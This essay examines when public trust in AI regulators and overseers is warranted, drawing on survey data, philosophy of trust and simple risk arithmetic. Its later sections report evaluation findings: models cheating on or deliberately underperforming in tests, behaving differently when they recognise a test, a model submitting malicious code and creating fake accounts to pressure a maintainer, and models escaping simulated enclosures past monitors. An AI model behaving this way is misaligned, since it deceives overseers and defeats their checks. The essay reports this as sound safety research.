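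Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in risk regulation*, compared these accounts using three sets of British data on GM food. Their results favoured the second, because trust seemed to reflect how acceptable people found GM food rather than cause it. A general good or bad feeling about GM food explained much of the connection between perceived risk, perceived benefit, trust and acceptance. People seemed to answer the more specific questions in line with this overall reaction.

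Surveys like these can show which account fits the data better, but they can't settle which way the cause runs. Lam, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Trust in Government and Effective Nuclear Safety Governance in Great Britain*, surveyed 1,007 people and found that those who saw more risk in new nuclear technologies also rated the government as less trustworthy. This fits either account, since the perceived risk may have lowered their trust in the government, or their distrust may have made the technologies seem riskier. The answer might also differ for a technology people have not yet made up their minds about.

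If trust in an AI regulator mostly follows from acceptance of AI, a campaign to increase that trust would do little to change how people feel about AI. A high trust score would also be weak evidence about the regulator, because much of it would reflect how people feel about the technology.

### Does openness raise trust?

Eiser and White list three main qualities that go with trust in people who manage risks: expertise, openness and honesty, and concern for others. The link between openness and trust is a correlation, so it doesn't show that regulators would earn more trust by being open. People may assume that an organisation they like is open without checking whether it is.

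Experiments can better test whether transparency builds trust by randomly showing some people more information than others. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues did this in the Netherlands and South Korea, in experiments published in 2013. Transparency did little to increase trust in government and sometimes reduced it, and the negative effect was stronger in South Korea. The experiments concerned government in general, so the results may not apply to a specialist safety regulator.

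A weak or negative effect of openness on trust isn't very surprising, because openness reveals failures as well as successes. If failures affect trust more, reporting both honestly could lower it. That wouldn't justify secrecy, since people who trust a regulator less after learning that it performs badly are better informed than before.

The kind of openness may matter more than the amount. In the British GM food survey of 2004, four measures stood out as especially important for maintaining trust in regulation: labels on GM products, public consultation, a test that could detect GM produce, and making biotechnology companies liable for any damage. Labels and tests let people check for themselves, and liability makes companies pay when things go wrong. Similarly, participants in Slovic's study gave more weight to a local board that could shut down the plant than to public hearings or tours.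 They seem to have valued being able to act on a problem more than hearing about it, although they were judging hypothetical measures.

### Does trust in institutions carry over to AI?

*Conditional Values* finds that trust in institutions is not consistently linked to trust in AI. It uses provisional World Values Survey data from 40,960 people in 24 countries, who said whether they thought AI was good or bad for humanity. The best predictor of a favourable answer was the belief that science and technology make the world better. This belief was regularly among the ten strongest predictors in 20 of the 24 countries, far more than the answer to any other question.

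Trust in institutions was a much less dependable predictor of people's views of AI. When the researchers accounted for other attitudes, having more confidence in the government than one's compatriots could be associated with an unfavourable view of AI. They also sorted people into eleven groups based on their values. Secular individualists with relatively weak confidence in institutions had the most favourable view of AI, with 62% thinking it was good for humanity, compared with 56% of "institution-trusting civic joiners".

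These differences are small, and the eleven groups together account for less than 1% of the variation in opinion. The study is exploratory, and all its findings are correlations.

The OECD survey, carried out in 2025, measured how confident people were that government agencies would use AI well themselves. Of six good outcomes listed, the largest group, 35% of people, was confident about none, and only 22% were confident about five or six. People were more likely to expect better-tailored services (43%) and lower costs (42%) than openness about where the government uses AI (34%) or protection of personal data (32%). They apparently trust governments more to get something useful out of AI than to take care of the people affected.

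In the survey, people were more optimistic about their government's use of AI if they trusted its institutions or thought it regulated new technologies appropriately. But high-trust countries were not always more optimistic. In Norway, where trust in public institutions is usually high, over 40% of people expressed low confidence in their government's use of AI. One possible explanation, which the survey can't test, is that trusting people within any one country give a new government project the benefit of the doubt, while national debates and past experience with digital services determine the country's overall level of optimism.

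*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* used a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults to estimate how well perceived risk and three measures of trust predicted support for slowing down AI development and for banning some kinds of advanced AI. The table shows the results when all four predictors are analyzed together, along with factors such as age and politics. A figure of 0.49 for perceived risk means that when perceived risk is one standard deviation higher, support is 0.49 standard deviations higher. A standard deviation is a measure of how much people vary.

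| | Support for slowing AI down | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Trust in government | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | -0.14 | No clear relationship |
| Trust in AI technology | -0.18 | -0.16 |

Perceived risk matters most by far. The positive figures for trust in government make sense if people want regulation more when they expect it to work. But that measure of trust is largely about the government's power to regulate AI, so the figures are weaker evidence than they appear. When a single question asked how much people trusted governments, the figures fell to 0.08 for both policies.

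Before any adjustment, people who trusted governments more were less likely to support slowing AI down, with a correlation of -0.28 (where -1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none). This is probably because people who trusted governments also tended to trust AI companies (a correlation of 0.68) and AI technology (0.62), and people who trusted those two saw less need to slow AI down. Trust in government goes with more support for regulation only when the analysis compares people with similar trust in companies and technology.

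This resembles the GM food results, in which a general feeling influenced several more specific judgements. If trust in the government and trust in AI companies rise and fall together, people are not distinguishing very sharply between the companies and their overseers.

### When trust recovers

Surveys taken at one moment can't show how trust changes after a scandal. In *Stability of AI Governance Systems*, Lai, Liang and Huang (2026) use a mathematical model to study those changes. They have not fitted the model to any real scandal, and their simulations involve five or ten imaginary people. The model concerns trust in AI that governments use to make public decisions, although much the same reasoning could apply to trust in an overseer.

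At each step in the model, a person's trust depends on how much trust the people around them have, on their own initial level of trust, and on how much controversy they perceive. Controversy lowers trust. It consists of a constant background level plus a memory of the past, which changes as follows:

new memory = γ × old memory + β × current controversy + α × current trust

Here γ (gamma) is the share of the old memory that remains after each step, and β (beta) is how strongly controversy leads to more controversy. α (alpha) represents the tendency of failures to attract more attention when people had high expectations.

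Ignoring the small effect of trust, any extra controversy is multiplied by γ + β at each step. If γ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, 90% of it remains after one step and about 35% after ten, so the scandal fades and trust recovers. If β is 0.6 instead, the extra controversy grows by 10% at each step and trust never recovers.

The exact condition for recovery includes the effects of trust and of people's influence on one another. Lai and colleagues put all of these into a matrix that turns the state of the system at one step into its state at the next. Trust recovers if the matrix's spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. This is roughly the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks at each step in the long run. In the simulations, the condition was very close to γ + β < 1. With γ at 0.5, recovery failed once β passed about 0.50, and with β at 0.3, it failed once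 γ passed about 0.70.

This condition does not depend on people's initial level of trust. A system with little trust can be stable, and a highly trusted one can be fragile if controversies lead to more controversies and people remember them for a long time. Recovery also slows sharply near the boundary, taking about ten times as long when the spectral radius is 0.99 as when it is 0.9.

Some of this follows from how Lai and colleagues designed the model. When controversy dies down, the simulated people drift back towards their original level of trust, so much of the recovery that Slovic thought difficult is built into the model. A single scandal also can't change γ or β, however bad it is, whereas in real life one serious betrayal might make people permanently quicker to suspect another.

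Lai and colleagues also warn against treating a recovery in trust as a good sign in itself. Trust may return because an institution has fixed what went wrong, or because people have stopped complaining about a problem it never fixed.

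## When is trust in an overseer warranted?

Trust in an overseer is warranted only with good evidence that the overseer is trustworthy. Philosophers disagree about what makes someone trustworthy, and some doubt that the word applies to institutions at all. Their accounts also imply different requirements for an overseer of AI.

### What makes someone trustworthy?

O'Neill and Bardrick (2017), in *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency*, name three standards of trustworthiness: honesty in claims and commitments, competence at the relevant task, and reliability in both. They consider these standards indispensable, though not the only ones that matter. A citizen can apply them to a narrow question, such as whether a testing institute is telling the truth about one AI model, without having to judge "the government" as a whole.

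Evidence of trustworthiness is hard to get because untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness. O'Neill points out in *What makes a Good Auditor?* that a false promise will fail if everyone can tell it is false. The financier Bernie Madoff, for example, hid his fraud for almost two decades. Popularity can't substitute for evidence because, as O'Neill remarks, 50,000 people who buy a biscuit can be wrong.

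In *Trust and Trustworthiness*, the political theorist Russell Hardin (2002) argues that I trust you because I think it is in your interest to take my interests seriously, typically because you want our relationship to continue. A garage that depends on repeat customers has such a reason to fix the brakes properly. For trust in an AI overseer to be warranted on this account, the officials who run it would need to lose something they value when they fail the public.

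Hardin thought citizens could rarely know this about officials. Faulkner (2018), in *Finding Trust in Government*, quotes his conclusion that for most citizens of large modern societies, trust in government is "conceptually and epistemologically impossible". Festenstein (2020), in *Political Trust, Commitment and Responsiveness*, describes Hardin's second reason, which is that citizens depend on the government's power and so have little hope of getting it to cooperate with them as an equal would.

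Möllering (2013), in *Trust without knowledge?*, accepts that trust in government may be overrated but thinks Hardin goes too far. Faulkner argues that trust doesn't have to rest on calculating anyone's interests. For example, someone waiting in a café for a friend thinks the friend ought to come, and presumes they will unless there is a particular reason for doubt. Festenstein adds that officials' interests are not always hard to discover, since people can ask who benefits from a politician's decisions and who funds the politician, and they often find out.

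Karen Jones objects that self-interest is the wrong kind of motive. In *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, she uses one of Hardin's own examples, from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. A merchant and an army officer profit together from army funds. When the officer's posting ends, the merchant keeps the money he has borrowed and denies they ever had an arrangement. The merchant had looked after the officer's interests only while he profited from it. A regulator who protects the public purely to advance her career might likewise stop when a company she regulates offers her a job.

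For Jones, a trustworthy person is competent in the relevant area and would treat the fact that someone is counting on her as a compelling reason to act. A person who acts only from fear of punishment isn't trustworthy in this sense, because once the threat is gone she has no reason to do what she is relied on to do. This matters for overseers whose work is largely hidden, since their staff will often know that nobody would find out if they took a shortcut.

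Jones also thinks that many people are almost trustworthy: they would do what others rely on them to do if it didn't clash with something else they care about. Reducing conflicts of interest can therefore make people more trustworthy without changing their characters. She wants people to show their trustworthiness through what they do, because trustworthiness that nobody can detect is no use. Watchdogs and certification boards can help with this when they work properly.

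One difficulty is that different people can count on the same person or institution for incompatible things. Jones gives the example of a spy, who has to betray one side to be trustworthy to the other. AI companies may count on a regulator to approve their systems quickly, while the public counts on it to take its time. The regulator can't do both, so calling it trustworthy means little unless we say to whom.

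Katherine Hawley's account of trust between individuals depends less on motives. Festenstein draws on it to argue that trusting someone to do something means thinking they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. I can trust a tennis opponent to play by the rules even if she wants to humiliate me. According to the University of St Andrews, where Hawley taught, commitments can be implicit, and people who want to be trusted should avoid taking on more than they can deliver.

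On this view, whether trust in an overseer is warranted depends largely on exactly what it has committed to do. Suppose an institute has promised only to test AI models and publish the results. It breaks no commitment if a company then releases a dangerous model, even if much of the public assumed the institute would prevent this. An overseer also commits itself to very little if it makes a vague promise, such as "trustworthy AI". *The epistemologies of trust* (2026) finds that people still don't agree on what that term means.

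Hawley was sceptical about extending the idea of trustworthiness to organisations. In *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations*, she compares a group's statement to a reading from a complex machine. We can hold the people who design, operate and maintain the machine responsible for its accuracy without supposing that the machine has given its word. She suggests that reliability may be all we need from groups. We can't demand that other individuals be reliable in every way that would suit us, so we need a word for the cases where they owe us reliability. But we can demand that public institutions be reliable in the respects that matter to us. A regulator that always sides with industry is predictable but not reliable in those respects.

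Fricker (2023), in *Diagnosing Institutionalized 'Distrustworthiness'*, replies that reliability alone can't explain what is wrong with some institutions, and uses a police interrogation method as her example. Her point applies to AI overseers too. Two institutes could each miss one dangerous model in five, one because its tests are crude and the other because its managers tone down bad results. They would be equally unreliable, but better tests would fix only the first.

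### Making distrust easy to act on

Outsiders can seldom see officials' motives, so some theorists look at what people can do when they suspect something is wrong. The political theorist Mark Warren, whom Festenstein quotes, observes that in politics nobody can assume that the interests of the truster and the trusted converge. Warren and others, including the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, argue that democratic institutions can earn trust by making distrust easy to act on. Citizens can vote a government out, take an agency to court, or bring their suspicions to a journalist or an opposition politician. Officials know that someone might do these things, even though most people rarely do most of them.

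This arrangement also informs people who aren't paying attention, because they can learn from the absence of a scandal. How much they learn depends on how good the critics are. Suppose critics never raise a false alarm and would expose a bad regulator nine times out of ten. Their silence then makes the odds that the regulator is good ten times higher. If the critics can't see any documents and would expose a bad regulator only one time in ten, their silence raises those odds by only about 11%.

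Hardin (2002) argues in *Liberal distrust* that liberalism began with distrust of the state, and that the main purpose of the American constitution was to restrict government. But a society can't function on distrust alone. Festenstein, discussing the work of Patti Tamara Lenard, notes that elections only check a government if voters trust officials to count the votes and the losing side to leave office. The power to punish an overseer is much less useful after a catastrophe than before one, so distrust has to be able to trigger an investigation early.

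### How can laypeople judge experts?

People who can't check an evaluation of an AI model are in much the same position as they are with doctors and computers, which they judge by indirect evidence. O'Neill mentions shoppers who know little about computers but can judge a brand name and a guarantee. She says such methods are fallible but not stupid.

In 2001, the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out the kinds of evidence a novice could use to choose between experts who disagree. In 2011, Elizabeth Anderson argued that ordinary people with internet access could apply similar tests to climate science. They can look at experts' track records, their interests, whether other experts agree with them, and how they respond to criticism.

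Track records can be useful even to people who don't understand the subject. In Goldman's example, a novice can't follow the calculations behind an eclipse prediction but can look up on the day to see if it comes true. An AI overseer could similarly publish forecasts of what new models will be able to do and let people compare them with what happens. Accurate forecasts would show some competence, but not a record of preventing catastrophes, which is much harder to establish.

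An expert's interests are often easier to check than their competence. People can ask who pays the expert, who might hire them next and what they stand to lose by speaking up. Having an interest doesn't make someone wrong, and excluding everyone with ties to AI companies would rule out many of the people who best understand the most capable models. An expert's claim is more informative when it goes against their interests, such as when an employee reports that their company's safeguards don't work.

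Agreement among experts is good evidence only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Suppose an expert is three times as likely to vouch for a safe model as for an unsafe one. One endorsement triples the odds that the model is safe, and five independent endorsements multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243. But if four of the experts just repeat the first, the odds still only triple. Five reports that all rely on a developer's own test results may be closer to one endorsement than to five.

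Finally, people can watch how experts deal with critics. Anderson counts it against someone if they keep repeating a claim without answering a public refutation of it. Laypeople can often notice that an agency has ignored an objection even when they can't tell whether the objection is right. Goldman warns, though, that a quick and confident reply may only show skill at debating.

These tests are relatively easy to apply to climate science, because nearly all the specialists agree on the main points. AI experts disagree widely about the probability of a catastrophe, so a layperson can't learn how large the risk is by counting how many experts hold each view. Counting may still help with narrower questions, such as whether an institute carried out a particular evaluation competently.

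Knowles and Richards see little reason to believe that the public could use the documentation that accompanies AI systems to make informed decisions, though some researchers compare it to nutrition labels. They want expert auditors to read it instead, and to build up a body of decisions, similar to case law, on which systems are acceptable. They suggest that explaining to the public how an AI system works could erode trust, by implying that people need to check it themselves. Instead, people need to know that someone with the right skills has the resources to examine AI systems and the authority to act on the results.

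O'Neill would agree that publishing documents isn't enough. She describes medical consent forms so complicated that patients sign them without understanding them. The forms protect doctors from liability, but she thinks patients might trust a doctor more for a simple and honest account of the treatment. Simplified information can also mislead. School league tables are easy to read, but they may treat high marks in different subjects as equal, which many people doubt they are. A single safety score for an AI model would probably rest on similar hidden assumptions.

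However, O'Neill rejects a system of "audit for the professionals, PR for the punters" and insists that non-experts get evidence they can understand. Her demand is compatible with much of what Knowles and Richards want if the evidence is about the auditors. A citizen who can't interpret a model's test results can still understand who did the testing, who paid for it, and what happened the last time a model failed.

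Knowles and Richards recommend that those who represent the system publicly acknowledge when they find a harmful AI system and withdraw it. This is useful evidence that a regulator has power and is willing to use it, but a regulator can also create that impression by punishing a few small companies. The number of enforcement cases should therefore be compared with the number of serious violations, since ten cases are reassuring if there were about ten violations but alarming if there were a thousand.

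Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, also favour outside assurances, although all of them worked at Google or Google DeepMind. They note that people often can't form beliefs about an organisation's motives, and discuss the view that people should then rely on laws, certification and other guarantees that reduce the need for trust, especially where interests may conflict. They would look for evidence about an AI assistant's design, its developer's practices and governance by third parties to judge whether trust in the assistant is justified.

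### How sure does someone need to be?

How sure people need to be that an overseer is good depends on what they stand to gain or lose by relying on it. *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust* traces this idea to a 1990 model by the sociologist James Coleman.

Suppose that relying on a good overseer gains B, relying on a bad one costs C, and withholding trust gains and costs nothing. If p is the probability that the overseer is good, the average result of trusting it is pB − (1 − p)C. This is positive when

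p > C/(B + C)

Let B be the benefit of trusting a good overseer and C the harm from trusting a bad one. If C equals B, trust is warranted if the overseer is more likely to be good than bad. If C is 9 times B, the probability that the overseer is good has to exceed 0.9, and if C is 99 times B, it has to exceed 0.99. People therefore need much stronger evidence to trust an overseer of catastrophic risks than to trust one that checks restaurant kitchens. Someone who starts at even odds needs three independent pieces of evidence that each triple the odds to pass 0.9, and five to pass 0.99.

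People's estimates of B and C can be manipulated. *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust* describes how recruiters for network marketing, in which sellers bring in more sellers, use stories to make the costs of joining look like benefits. For example, they present having to recruit friends and family as doing them a favour. The recruit then decides rationally, but based on wrong estimates. A government could likewise make its regulator seem good enough, without improving it, by exaggerating the benefits of AI or playing down its dangers.

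The calculation also assumes that withholding trust costs nothing, which is often false. O'Neill cites parents who mistrusted the MMR vaccine and so exposed their own and other people's children to measles. If people reject a mediocre AI regulator and the result is no regulator, they may be worse off than before. Suppose withholding trust costs D, whether or not the overseer is good. Trust then pays when

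p > (C − D)/(B + C)

If C is 99 times B and D is 49 times B, the threshold falls from 0.99 to 0.5. A 50% chance that the overseer is good could therefore justify relying on it if the alternative is bad enough.

This is a serious objection to demanding near-certainty, but it depends on what the alternative is. If distrust leads to a better regulator, withholding trust is beneficial and the threshold rises instead. Overseers also have an incentive to exaggerate D, because they can excuse almost any failing by saying "it's us or nothing." Some of the harm that a bad overseer allows will happen whether or not people trust it, so that harm belongs in D as well as in C, and one person's distrust may do little to reduce it.

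The threshold is also lower for warnings than for reassurances, because believing a false reassurance about a dangerous model could be disastrous, while believing a false warning might only delay a useful product. If heeding a true warning does nine times as much good as heeding a false one does harm, a source's warnings are worth heeding when they have more than a 10% chance of being right. So it can be consistent to act on an agency's warnings while doubting its reassurances.

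### Is more trust better?

Overseers and governments often treat more public trust as a goal in itself. In *Worthy of Trust?*, Maggetti and Busuioc (2025) oppose trying to maximise trust, which they call a "feel-good" concept that no one can be against. In *AI Governance and (Dis)Trust*, Busuioc and Maggetti complain that many studies look for "levers" to increase people's trust in AI, often without examining whether the systems deserve it. They worry that this will produce "manufactured trust", particularly as governments adopt AI systems that often fail. They think some vigilance is crucial to keeping AI fair, transparent and accountable.

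An argument made about trust in the AI systems that governments use applies at least as well to overseers. Publicity is usually cheaper than better inspections, so an agency that judges its managers by its poll ratings gives them a reason to spend money on publicity. If the publicity works, people will stop asking the questions that might have exposed the agency's weaknesses.

Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Healthy distrust in AI systems* that distrust can be necessary for building meaningful trust. They think people have good reason to distrust even a well-designed AI system if someone is using it against their interests. Improving the system or advertising it better wouldn't remove that reason.

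The main reply is that institutions need some trust to function. The political scientist Margaret Levi describes a virtuous circle in well-functioning democracies, in which citizens recognise that their government is trustworthy and respond by complying with its policies and cooperating willingly. An AI overseer might need engineers to report problems, companies to share information before the law requires it, and the public to follow its advice in an emergency. An engineer who expects the agency to bury her report or leak her name will probably keep quiet.

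Constant checking can also damage trust. Faulkner distinguishes between predicting that people will behave well and expecting it of them because it is the right thing to do. Measures that help with prediction, such as sanctions and compulsory transparency, can undermine the second kind of trust. An inspector who has to document every decision for a suspicious superior may start choosing what is easiest to justify on paper over what best serves the public.

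Busuioc and Maggetti accept part of this reply, acknowledging that unconditional distrust of AI in the public sector may make government less legitimate and less effective. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what overseers should aim for. Levi's circle gives little support to trust campaigns, since it begins with a trustworthy government, and citizens cooperate because they recognise that it is trustworthy. If their trust came from publicity, they would cooperate with a government that might not deserve it.

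How much trust an overseer needs also depends on its job. A tax office needs millions of people to fill in their forms honestly. An AI regulator that can legally demand documents from a handful of frontier developers could do much of its work even if most of the public disliked it. It would need public trust mainly when it had to warn people.

### Conditions for warranted trust

These arguments suggest six conditions for warranted trust in an overseer of catastrophic AI risks. An overseer has to meet all six, which is harder than it may sound. If competence, power and independence are unrelated, someone who is 95% sure that an agency is competent, 95% sure that it has enough power and 95% sure that it is independent should be only about 86% sure that it is all three, which is already below the 0.9 threshold.

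- **A named authority.** People can find out which body is responsible for a given risk and what it has committed itself to doing about it.
- **Competence.** Its staff have the skills and resources to recognise dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards.
- **Power.** It can get the information it needs from developers, and it can make them change or stop what they are doing.
- **Independence.** Neither its staff nor the people who fund and appoint them gain by going easy on developers.
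- **Checkable evidence.** Outside experts can test its claims, and everyone else can understand enough to judge whether those experts are satisfied.
- **Correction of errors.** It admits and fixes its mistakes, and if it refuses, someone else can force it to.

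## Why is trust harder to justify for catastrophic risks than for ordinary ones?

An overseer of catastrophic AI risks needs much the same qualities as a restaurant inspector to deserve trust, but they are far harder to check in the overseer. Food poisoning is common enough to reveal bad inspections. The AI overseer has to prevent events that have never happened, and the models it oversees change every few months.

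### The missing track record

Aviation regulators can point to a long record of flights. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price puts commercial aviation at about 100,000 flights a day, with roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. For AI catastrophes, the record is only a few years without one, in the one world we can observe.

Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is the same every year, p, and each year is independent of the others. The probability of n years without a catastrophe is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%, because a quiet record would be very surprising if the risk were any higher. Solving for p gives

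p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Years without a catastrophe | Upper bound on the yearly risk |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

ChatGPT came out four years ago, in November 2022. The absence of a catastrophe since then rules out, at 95% confidence, only a yearly risk above 53%. The actual risk may be far lower, but four years is too short a time to show that. Showing that the yearly risk is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

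A record without catastrophes is also weak evidence that an overseer is good. Suppose the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 0.1% under a good overseer and 5% under a bad one. Four years without a catastrophe are almost certain under the good overseer but also 81% likely under the bad one, so they raise the odds that the overseer is good by a factor of only about 1.2. Even thirty such years would raise the odds by a factor of only about 4.5.

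NASA had this problem with the Space Shuttle, which had flown 24 times without losing a crew before *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing all seven people on board. Price recounts that NASA's managers said they aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100. Even if the engineers were right, there was a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row, so the clean record couldn't settle who was right.

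These calculations all assume a constant risk, but the risk from AI changes over time. The models of 2022 were much less capable, so years without a catastrophe then are weak evidence about the safety of the models of 2026. As an extreme example, if the annual risk doubled each year, from 6.25% to 12.5%, 25%, 50% and finally 100%, there would still be a 31% chance of four years without a catastrophe before the certain one in the fifth. Better safeguards could also reduce the risk over time, but the record is too short to show whether it is rising or falling.

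### When punishment comes too late

People can trust many institutions partly because those responsible for a failure will be held accountable and its cause will be fixed. After an air crash, investigators find the cause, and airlines change their aircraft or procedures. Price points out that we cannot rely on trial and error to learn how to manage novel risks. If the first failure kills millions of people, dismissing the head of the regulator will come too late to protect them.

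The threat of punishment might still make officials more careful beforehand, but even a careless official who serves for five years while the yearly risk is 1% has a 95% chance of leaving before anything happens. Punishment is also limited, because an official can lose a job or go to prison whether the failure kills ten people or ten million. The public therefore needs good evidence about an overseer before a catastrophe, and most of that evidence has to come from tests.

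### What tests can and cannot predict

IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* distinguishes two kinds of structured tests, or evaluations, of AI models. Capability evaluations test what a model can do, such as whether it can persuade people to do things they otherwise wouldn't. Propensity evaluations test how it tends to behave, such as whether it resists being shut down.

Developers cannot test a model in every possible environment, so they rely on proxies, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges ("alignment" means that a model behaves as its developers intend). Some serious failures may be too rare to appear in routine use, or may require conditions that no existing test includes. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very hard to make results informative outside the settings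 tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said the problem gets worse as testers move from single models to groups of AI agents.

Test results can also be inaccurate for the settings they do cover. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. A model may appear to have an ability it lacks if it exploits a flaw in a task, or appear less dangerous than it is if it recognises a test and performs badly on purpose.

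Conrad Stosz of the research non-profit Transluce told NPR that evaluation results are among the industry's best evidence about safety. Mallen sees fairly strong evidence that when current models game a task, they aren't doing it for some long-term goal beyond the task. This is evidence about loss of control, but only for current models. OpenAI warns that evidence that justified confidence in one generation may not be enough for the next.

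### Models that recognise a test

AI models may behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, which they increasingly do. In a pre-release test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, AISI found that in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated.

Anthropic looked for signs inside the model that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice, and found them in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company hardly estimates how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without such estimates, readers can't tell how far to discount the reassuring results.

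Models can behave worse in tests than in real use. OpenAI compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real work with its programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). How the models interpreted the test's purpose seems to have mattered. They succeeded in 61% of attempts where they identified it correctly, but in only 23% of those where they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions. The test cases only roughly matched the real ones, and six models is a small sample. Still, models that scored better in the test tended to do better in real use, so the test was some help in comparing them.

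In 5% to 24% of the real cases, the same models also wrote that they were being tested. A model that makes this mistake might do real damage while treating it as pretend. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a cybersecurity test and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model thinks nothing is real.

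AISI made its testing more realistic by simulating a coding agent at work inside an AI company, which substantially reduced how often models considered that they might be under test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used simulated work at an AI lab to examine whether four models would sabotage safety research. But OpenAI notes that a setting realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so testers have to keep improving the realism to keep their tests equally effective.

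### Watching models in use

If tests can't guarantee good behaviour, overseers might hope developers will catch bad behaviour as it happens. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a common monitoring approach, in which one AI agent reviews another's actions and written reasoning. The post also acknowledges that developers cannot yet guarantee their systems will always behave as intended.

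A model's written reasoning is less useful for oversight when the model can do more without it. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could, without writing down any working, solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

AISI also told models to break out of simulated enclosures while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. It tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. In the weakest enclosure, the model refused to try in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes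 a lot of reasoning.

In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to map the ways oversight could degrade. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. In a letter to the prime minister, described in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, AISI said there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. This admission is to AISI's credit, but it also limits how much reassurance AISI can honestly offer.

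### Evidence that overseers cannot publish

Although a restaurant can display its inspection report, an overseer can't publish a detailed account of how a model helped to design a pathogen, because part of the account would be instructions for making one.

Late in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some data encryption. According to ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI*, the companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing their methods or timelines. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reports that the US National Security Agency called such discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption, while its joint statement with other officials described the risk as not immediate and widespread. These two statements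 are compatible, but the public has no way to check either one.

Other secrets protect a company from its competitors. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. Slowing those developers might make the world safer, but it would certainly help Anthropic, and readers can't tell from a redacted paragraph whether it was withheld for safety or for commercial advantage.

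METR was at least able to reveal that the redactions existed and whether its conclusions depended on them. METR admits that readers have to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). Trust can still be warranted despite secrecy if several independent groups see the same material and are free to disagree in public. Otherwise, the overseer can use the same redactions to hide its own mistakes.

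### Models that outgrow their tests

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tracked METR's "time horizon", the length of task (measured by how long a skilled human takes) that a model completes half the time. On METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold in a year. If that continues, a rule that takes 18 months to get from first draft to enforcement will apply to models with a time horizon about 32 times as long as when drafting began.

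Task length is a rough guide to danger, because models improve unevenly. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But task length has grown almost as fast in cybersecurity, which matters more directly for catastrophic risk. AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 revised this to 4.7 months. The next two models it reported on exceeded both trends. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, the longest task in the set would take a human 12 hours, too short to show where the best models would start to fail.

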